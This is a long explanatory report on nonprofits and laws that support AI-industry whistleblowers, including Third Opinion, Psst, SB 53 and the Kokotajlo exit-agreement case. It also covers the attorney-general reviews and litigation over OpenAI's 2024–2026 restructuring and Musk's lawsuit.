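Trackers and scorecards depend mostly on what companies publish. Employees can see what a company leaves out, but one who notices something worrying may not know whether it is dangerous, whom she is allowed to tell, or how to pay a lawyer if the company fires her. Several nonprofits help with these problems, mostly for free.

A hypothetical engineer, Dana, works at a large AI company in California on the software that delivers a new model to customers. She notices that the company tested one version for dangerous capabilities and then released a later version that had received more training. The change may have been trivial, or the safety team may have repeated the tests. Dana isn't on that team, and her contract forbids her to discuss the company's work with outsiders.

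### Asking experts without revealing secrets

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin and formerly called OAISIS, runs a free service for people with doubts like Dana's. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, it works like this:

1. Dana writes a question that contains nothing confidential and would not give her or her employer away, even to a knowledgeable colleague.
2. She submits it from a private device through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI stores no email address, so she has to log back in to look for replies.
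3. AIWI's staff improve the question with her, usually on an anonymous call, and discuss which experts to ask. She can suggest experts, and can refuse to send the question to anyone whose name she doesn't know.
4. Experts who accept the confidentiality terms receive the question. AIWI passes their answers and any follow-up questions back and forth, which can take several weeks.
5. Dana decides what to do next, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

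"Should we have retested our new model before we released it?" would be a bad question, because it would reveal that a company recently released a model without retesting it. AIWI recommends asking about thresholds instead, so Dana could ask how much extra training a model can have before its earlier safety tests stop being informative, and what leading companies have said publicly about this. AIWI also suggests having an AI model on her own computer rewrite the question to remove her writing style.

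These precautions limit what Dana can learn, because the answer to her question depends on how much extra training the model had, which she can't reveal. The service is therefore more useful for finding out what is normal in the industry than for judging a particular incident. AIWI doesn't promise that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right, and it doesn't say in its description of the service how many people have used it.

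Third Opinion also lacks legal privilege, the rule that generally keeps a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court. In *Launching Third Opinion*, AIWI's founders acknowledged that a court could force them to hand over any conversations they had not yet deleted. Encryption doesn't prevent this, but Dana can avoid the risk by asking a question that contains no secrets.

### Finding a lawyer, and the money to pay one

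If the answers worry her, Dana needs a lawyer before she gives anyone the details. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists seven organizations that support whistleblowers, including Whistleblower Aid, which represented Frances Haugen when she disclosed internal Facebook documents. AIWI will help Dana choose one, but tells her not to describe her concern, because that conversation isn't privileged either. Her lawyer can then bring in AI experts under privilege, and Dana can tell them how much extra training the model had, which she could not do through Third Opinion.

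AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and reports that whistleblowers' incomes are 7 to 10 percent lower on average. It lists three groups that offer free, privileged advice and can also pay some of the costs.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, has a defense fund for AI safety whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund pays for outside lawyers, court fees, technical consultants and responses to subpoenas. It can also support a whistleblower's relatives or a journalist who helped. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, but LASST prefers to pay after they have incurred the expense, and it cannot pay their rent. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. AIWI's November 2025 comparison includes it, but Civic Tech Field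 Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it "Inactive" in April 2026.

The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. Its fund can pay for lawyers, temporary relocation, security, counseling and some living expenses. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* says an application takes one or two days. This money could matter more to Dana than a free lawyer if she lost her salary and her visa or health insurance depended on her job.

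The Signals Network received 556 requests and directly supported 79 people in 2025, according to its *2025 in focus*. The growth rates given there imply about 151 requests and 40 people supported the year before, so the share of requests that led to direct support fell from about 26 percent to 14 percent. Some requests were presumably unsuitable, but demand grew faster than the network's capacity. The network disclosed in *289% increase in 2025!* (2025) that it had considered cutting its protection program in mid-2025.

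Few of these people worked in AI. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* puts technology and AI together at 11 percent of the 2025 cases, or about nine people. All but one of the 79 stayed anonymous, according to the network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), and the one who was named had alleged corruption in a government department. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the network serves AI insiders, although the anonymity may be a sign that the network protects them.

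The third group, Psst, takes a different approach from the other two.

### Finding colleagues with the same concern

Dana may suspect that her colleagues are worried too. If each will speak up only after someone else has, nobody will, even if they all agree. Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer and co-founder of Psst, told TIME that she wanted to solve this "first mover problem." In January 2025 Psst opened the Safe, an online deposit box for employees in technology and government.

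Dana would enter her concern on the Psst website, and her browser would encrypt it before sending it. She could ask to speak to a lawyer, which normally happens within five days, or ask Psst to wait until someone else submitted a similar concern. Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that it can match entries. When two entries match, its lawyers decrypt them and contact each person separately, without revealing either one's identity to the other. The two can later choose to act together or stay anonymous to each other.

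Conversations with Psst's lawyers are privileged, even if Dana uses an anonymous email address. But Psst's legal team holds the key to the Safe, and TIME noted that an opponent could sue to get it. Psst promises to fight any such suit. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst* describes a prototype that would reduce this risk. It splits each encrypted report into fragments, stores them on independent servers, and releases them only when enough matching reports have arrived, so Psst would have nothing readable to hand over before then.

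The Safe needs many more users to work as intended. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits, and found at least one match. If every pair of deposits were equally likely to match, 200 deposits would produce about thirteen times as many matches as 55, because the number of possible pairs would rise from 1,485 to 19,900. But so far most people have asked for a lawyer straight away, and Psst may be more useful to them as a law office than as a matching service.

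| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI insiders with US legal issues, and their supporters | Technology insiders worldwide | Whistleblowers worldwide, in many industries |
| What the money covers | Legal costs | Legal and living costs, security, counseling | Legal and short-term living costs, relocation, security, counseling |
| Published case numbers | None | About 100 requests in the first year | 556 requests and 79 people supported in 2025 |
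| Published grant sizes | None | None | None |

Psst also has the best-documented cases. It helped a group of former Microsoft employees disclose that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to cut carbon emissions. Because they acted as a group, Gibson said, Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information. In 2025 Psst advised Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, and found him a lawyer to sue Meta at no cost to him. Baig alleges that Meta ignored serious security flaws, which Meta denies. Neither case was about catastrophic risk at a frontier AI developer, and none of the three groups appears to have said publicly that it has handled such a case.

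### Reporting inside the company

Dana's lawyer might suggest that she start with the company's own reporting channel, as most whistleblowers do. In 2021, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had first raised the matter internally. But 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This figure is not very surprising, since a company can hardly punish someone it hasn't identified, but it is a good reason to see a lawyer before reporting anything.

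She would also want to know who reads the reports and what happens to the people who send them. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about these procedures. If the company published its policy, employees could read it without asking anyone, and outside lawyers could point out its weaknesses.

AIWI therefore started a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025. AIWI's *AI Companies* announced the campaign's coalition, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Psst and The Signals Network. The campaign asked companies to publish their whole policy, including who can report, what they can report and who investigates. It also asked them to publish results, such as the number of reports, the outcomes and the share of reporters who later left the company.

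Of the six companies AIWI targeted, only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Google told the institute its code of conduct was public and that it had several internal policies on whistleblowing. One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through an outside provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about him. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of the system. Two months later, it dropped its pause pledge, which makes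 the channel less useful because it covers one fewer promise.

OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. AIWI made several criticisms of it, including that the protection from retaliation might not be legally binding. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had earlier pointed out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

The campaign deserves only part of the credit for these changes. Anthropic had already told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more, and both companies acted within weeks of January 1, 2026, when SB 53 began to require large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not require them to publish the policy, so public pressure may have helped there. By AIWI's count in December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published nothing or only fragments,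 and none of the six companies had published results.

### What the law protects

Whether Dana's report would be protected depends on her job, what she reports and to whom. California's Labor Code already protected employees in every industry from retaliation for reporting a violation of the law to the government or inside their company. But a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that group's report, argued that new protection for reporting violations would add little unless it also covered substantial and specific dangers to the public.

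SB 53 does cover them, within limits. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee," or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

- The company has violated SB 53.
- Its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, and can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists.

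If a whistleblower sues and shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and pay her legal fees. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the internal reporting channel and tell their directors and officers about the reports every quarter.

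A covered employee, however, must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Dana's job is to deliver the model to customers, so she is probably not covered.

| What the employee reports | Safety staff | Other staff, such as Dana |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke its safety framework, and so SB 53 | SB 53 and the Labor Code's general rule | The Labor Code's general rule |
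| A lawful practice that creates a catastrophic risk | SB 53 | No specific protection |
| A lawful practice that creates a smaller danger | No specific protection | No specific protection |

If the company's framework promises to test every version it releases, the untested release would violate SB 53, and the general rule would protect Dana if she told the Attorney General. If the framework promises only to test "as appropriate," the same release is probably lawful and she would probably lose that protection, although the danger is the same. Vague frameworks therefore leave employees with fewer problems they can report with legal protection.

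The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would close much of this gap. It covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations." Violations include failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

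Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with support from both parties on May 15, 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee the same day and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman to act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

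Dana would have other options if she worked in the company's Paris office. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover reports about violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, from August 2026. The directive also protects contractors, and it covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. It protects people who go to the press under some conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public. But the conduct has to be related to EU rules, so the directive might not cover reports of a danger those rules don't address.

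### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also keep people quiet with money, as OpenAI did until 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* tells the story of the researcher who exposed the practice. Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's future profits that they had already earned.

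Kokotajlo refused. In a May 11 comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the equity he had given up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticize OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

On May 17, Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman apologized and said the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause, but Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from theirs. AIWI cites a LessWrong post estimating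 that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Only five have publicly confirmed their release, but others may have had no reason to announce it.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, set up anonymous reporting, accept open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who disclosed risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened a few months earlier.

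Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July that the agreements had illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. The SEC is not publicly known to have acted. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Anthropic dropped similar terms from its severance contracts. Some former OpenAI employees later filed an amicus brief in the dispute over the company's restructuring.

Kokotajlo succeeded before Psst or Third Opinion existed. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the letter's signatories for free, but he first approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story, when Kokotajlo had already risked his equity. A service like LASST's could have helped Kokotajlo before he made that decision, and might help employees who are less willing to risk their savings.

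AIWI credits the case with influencing SB 53, though it acknowledges in a later collection of cases that the direct link is unknown. The working group whose recommendations shaped the law did refer to the letter. The change in OpenAI's contracts is much easier to attribute to Kokotajlo and Piper, because it came within days of their disclosures.

### Awards from the government

Most people won't risk $2 million for the right to criticize a former employer. Governments sometimes pay whistleblowers, which gives insiders a reason to speak up. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a similar share of the money recovered. Lawyers take strong cases for a percentage of the award, so these whistleblowers can hire them without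 help from donors.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied whether awards matter. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light. Employees exposed about 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result.

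Dyck and colleagues estimated the effect of awards by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so people who report fraud there can often get an award under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The researchers also found no sign that awards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

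The study is a good argument for awards where they are available, although health care differs from other industries in many ways and the sample includes only discovered frauds. A difference of 27 percentage points is large, and it is hard to think of another reason why hospital employees would be so much more willing to report fraud than bank employees.

Dana probably couldn't get an award. An award is a share of a penalty, so it requires a violation, a penalty and a program that covers it. A lawful release would bring no penalty, and SB 53 offers no awards even when a company violates it. If California did pay 30 percent of the $1 million maximum penalty, Dana would receive $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Awards work well for fraud because the whistleblower reports money already stolen, but if Dana's warning prevented a disaster, there might be no damage to recover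 and no penalty.

Some AI cases would fit better. A company that misled investors about its safety testing might owe penalties to the SEC, and one that lied about safety to win a federal contract might be liable under the False Claims Act. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes a proposal in Congress to reward reports of illegal AI chip exports. Companies could owe large fines for such exports, so the awards could be generous.

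Even then, an award comes only after the government wins, which can take years, and a whistleblower who has just lost her job needs money for next month's rent. Donors could pay her rent whether or not the case succeeds. If more award programs covered AI, donors could leave the fraud cases to lawyers and concentrate on dangers that are still legal.

### The donors' goals and the client's

The support groups' donors and staff often have their own reasons for wanting a disclosure, while an insider like Dana might simply want to keep her career. *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* describes a mission of using American courts and public advocacy to make technology safer, with a focus on catastrophic risks. AIWI advises insiders and also lobbies their employers.

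Suppose the company offers Dana $500,000 to settle a retaliation claim if she agrees never to discuss it. She might be wise to accept, while a donor who worries about AI risk would rather see a public trial. Under American legal ethics rules, a third party may pay a client's lawyer only if the client consents and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client decides whether to settle. But a fund that decides case by case whether to pay can still pressure a client without giving instructions, because the client knows it might decline the next bill. Dana should ask for written confirmation that her funding doesn't depend on whether she settles or goes public.

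The groups say they leave such decisions to the client. AIWI says that support organizations will never require a disclosure, and Psst tells insiders that they can walk away at any point. No public evidence shows that any group has broken these promises, but confidentiality would make a breach hard to discover. The groups could help show that they aren't pushing people to speak by publishing how many clients decided to say nothing. AIWI asks AI companies for comparable figures about their internal channels, so it could reasonably publish figures for its own service first.

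### Leaks and trust inside companies

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Disclosures could also create a security risk, since an employee trying to reveal poor security could unintentionally help a thief steal a model's weights.

The support groups try to prevent careless disclosures. Third Opinion accepts no confidential information, LASST won't support people who obtained information illegally, and Psst and The Signals Network tell newcomers not to attach documents to their first message. Psst's Safe accepts non-public information, which goes to lawyers rather than the press. AIWI's founders argue that Third Opinion reduces leaks, because employees who can't find out whether a problem is real may turn to the media. That seems plausible, though nobody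 has measured it.

Many insiders already go straight to journalists. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI and technology companies did so anonymously, six of them involving OpenAI and five xAI. It relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Insiders who talk to reporters without legal advice may be easier to identify than they think. In one case, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to identify who had seen the information. OpenAI has also subpoenaed nonprofit critics, in some cases seeking information about their contacts with former employees.

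Outside support may also make companies more secretive internally. If managers expect any message to reach a lawyer or a newspaper, they may write less down and let fewer people see safety problems. Gibson herself thinks technology companies responded to Haugen's disclosures by restricting access to information and watching employees more closely. Such secrecy would hurt safety, since engineers like Dana can't notice a missing test if they aren't allowed to see the results.

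AIWI replies that companies benefit when employees speak up. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That is a correlation, and better-run companies may encourage more reporting. The study also covers internal channels, not outside lawyers. Still, a company worried about employees going outside could make that less tempting by giving Dana a channel she trusts and telling her whether anyone had retested the model.

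## Legal challenges to corporate restructurings

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 its board created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and staff. The charity controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited what investors could earn. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their stake. The charity would get any profits above the caps.

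In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The charity would own shares in the new company but no longer control it. Many people objected, but hardly any had standing to sue OpenAI.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue

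Shareholders can sue if a company's directors misuse its assets, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to identify. OpenAI's mission, for example, might benefit all of the world's roughly eight billion people, who could all sue OpenAI if potential beneficiaries had standing.

American law therefore leaves most of this work to state attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity." California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in his state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, so it had to deal with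 both.

Few private parties can sue to challenge a charity's restructuring. A charity's directors usually can, but they may be the people whose decision is in dispute. Donors normally lose control of their money once they give it, unless they attached enforceable conditions. California's Attorney General can also let a private person sue on the public's behalf, as a "relator." Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, applied for this status, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025. Musk had already sued in his own name, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust.

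These limits protect charities from repeated lawsuits, but an outsider who thinks an attorney general settled for too little generally can't appeal. The public therefore depends on officials who also have other concerns. OpenAI, for example, brings California jobs and tax revenue, and when Bonta announced his agreement with the company, he listed its commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won.

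### What outsiders can do instead

A group without standing can still file an amicus brief in someone else's case. The main expense is a lawyer's time. A hypothetical brief that takes 80 hours at $600 an hour would cost $48,000, though lawyers often write them for free. In a federal trial court, the group normally needs the judge's permission to file, and the judge doesn't have to respond to its arguments. The brief may have no effect if the parties settle or the court decides the case on a different issue.

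A petition or open letter to an attorney general doesn't need an existing lawsuit. A persuasive one takes about as much legal research as a brief, but adding signatures takes little work. This route can achieve the most because attorneys general can demand documents, negotiate and sue, but they can also ignore the letter.

Complaints to other regulators cost little to file, but each regulator can deal with only part of the problem. The SEC, for example, can make a company correct what it tells investors, but it doesn't decide whether a charity received a fair price for its assets.

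Public records requests cost almost nothing. Agencies can usually withhold their investigative files, but even a refusal can be informative. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), by Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, reports that by July 2026 Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to a records request. It doesn't report what the investigation covered. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups.

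Any of these steps can cost more than expected, because a company may respond with legal demands. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that OpenAI subpoenaed its nonprofit critics during the litigation over its restructuring.

### How OpenAI changed its plan

Both attorneys general were already examining OpenAI when it announced the December 2024 plan. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, after news reports of a coming restructuring. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which implies a start around April 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked him in January 2024 to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status.

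Encode filed its amicus brief in Musk's case in late December 2024. Encode supported Musk's request for an injunction, a court order that would have frozen the restructuring until trial, and argued that the plan would weaken OpenAI's commitment to safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial.

On April 9, more than 50 groups led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and halt the restructuring (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025). They also wanted him to have the charity's assets valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work."

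Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case. They argued that the charity's control of the business had been a crucial part of OpenAI's strategy, had helped it recruit, and was a fundamental safeguard for the mission. Unlike Encode, they could describe from experience what OpenAI had told its staff about the structure. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted the brief as evidence that creating the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 had been good for the mission. The quotations are accurate, but the former employees were defending the charity's control, which the December plan would have ended.

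Later in April a coalition called Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included former employees and law professors, asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, but the charity would appoint its directors and be a large shareholder. Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the April petitioners wanted him to block a conversion that nobody was considering.

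The petition described OpenAI's old plan because it predated the company's decision to drop it. But critics still had much to object to in the new plan, which would require directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and would remove the caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain set out its remaining concerns in a second letter on May 12.

### The agreement of October 2025

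OpenAI and California signed California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Delaware announced similar terms the next day. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. These were the main conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
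- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
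- Senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Attorney General can hire experts to review anything that requires this notice, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The organization under review pays the examiner but doesn't choose them, as in Gujarat since 2015.

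Only OpenAI and the Attorney General are parties to the memorandum, so outsiders can't enforce it, just as they can't enforce SB 53. It also sets no fine for violations. Most of the Foundation's power depends on a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the earlier structure and the December plan. Some of its main comparisons are:

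| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the charity control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the charity govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Must OpenAI stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI? | Yes, under its Charter | Not by default | Yes, under its Charter |
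| What is the charity's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The coalition called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still inherently contrary to the charitable mission. It most regretted that the charity had lost its right to govern AGI, since OpenAI had created its business to fund that.

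#### Whether the charity got a fair price

The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, while news reports in January 2025 had put its planned stake at about $30 billion. Some of the difference comes from OpenAI's rising valuation. At the roughly $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's 26 percent, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share added roughly $35 billion to $85 billion.

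In return, the charity gave up its claim to profits above the caps, which might have been worth nothing or far more than $130 billion. The Not For Private Gain coalition couldn't judge the exchange because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the right to extra shares. The coalition also worried that this right would reward the Foundation for favoring speed over caution, because it pays off only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

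Aguilar and Bracy complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the price was fair. Jennings did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal, but her announcement includes no valuation, so the public cannot check the price.

#### Whether the charity is really in control

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since appeared. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and had met no resistance. Outsiders don't know why the committee wanted the delays, so it's hard to tell how much the company gave up by agreeing to them.

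The other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every common share has one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent isn't enough to block a removal, but holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining 74 percent would have to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors could therefore threaten a director with removal, but they would struggle to take over the board.

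A greater weakness is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. They have to put the mission first when acting for the Foundation and weigh shareholders' interests when acting for the company. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little because its board members would mostly be dismissing themselves.

### What the interventions achieved

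| Intervention | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Encode's brief, December 2024 | An injunction against the restructuring | The judge refused |
| Coalition petition to Bonta, April 2025 | An investigation, a valuation, and a transfer of assets to independent charities | His investigation continued; OpenAI's charity kept its assets and got a 26% stake |
| Former employees' brief, April 2025 | Continued control by the charity | OpenAI agreed in May to keep it, in a weaker form |
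| Not For Private Gain's letters, April and May 2025 | No restructuring; then better protection for the mission | The restructuring went ahead, with the mission first on safety and security |

The results were closer to the demands made to the attorneys general than to those made to the court, but OpenAI had several other reasons to change its plan.

The attorneys general have the strongest claim to credit for OpenAI dropping its December plan. Both had the power to sue and were investigating before Encode or the April coalition intervened. Jennings's office says OpenAI dropped the plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Her office has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also said that its board decided after talks with the two offices and with civic leaders.

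Investors probably made OpenAI more willing to compromise. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in early 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of the year. This deadline explains why OpenAI wouldn't do what some critics wanted and keep its old structure. It also gave the attorneys general leverage, because a long court fight could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. It doesn't explain why the charity stayed in control, since few investors would have asked for that.

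Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure because it threatened to undo the restructuring later. In February 2025 he also offered $97.4 billion for the charity. OpenAI called the offer a sham bid by a competitor, but it gave critics a figure more than three times the $30 billion stake then under discussion. The bid may have helped the charity get a larger share, although its effect can't be separated from that of the states' own financial analysis.

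Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says the coalition was one of the driving forces behind California's investigation, and that the investigation led OpenAI to drop its plan. The investigation seems to have begun about a year before the April petition, so the petition can't have started it. Individual members may have approached Bonta earlier, and the petition may have persuaded him to press harder.

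The best evidence for outside influence comes from the months after OpenAI's May announcement. In a letter on May 15, OpenAI still described directors who would balance the mission against other interests. By October, directors had to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain had written between the announcement and OpenAI's letter, and it says the final terms addressed many of its concerns. But Jennings says she had wanted safety to come first since her review began, so her office might have obtained the same term without any outside letters.

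The attorneys general probably changed OpenAI's plan, and the groups helped them by supplying legal arguments and showing that the public cared. Even a small contribution to that result would be a good outcome for a few letters.

### Musk's trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had donated without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google, according to The Decoder (2026).

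After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had argued for a time limit of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the case in August 2024, about five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, May 18, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes. She dismissed the claims as untimely.

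The jurors answered only questions about timing, so they didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they didn't decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. They also didn't consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival business.

Musk called the result a technicality, warned that it would set a precedent for looting charities, and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's warning about precedent seems exaggerated, because a jury's finding that one donor waited too long doesn't bind other courts or stop an attorney general from bringing a case.

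The verdict left unsettled the issues that Encode and the former employees had written about. But Musk's suit helped other critics by requiring OpenAI's leaders to testify and produce documents, which no petition could have done. Kolter's account of the two delayed models came out this way, as did text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives about OpenAI's board.

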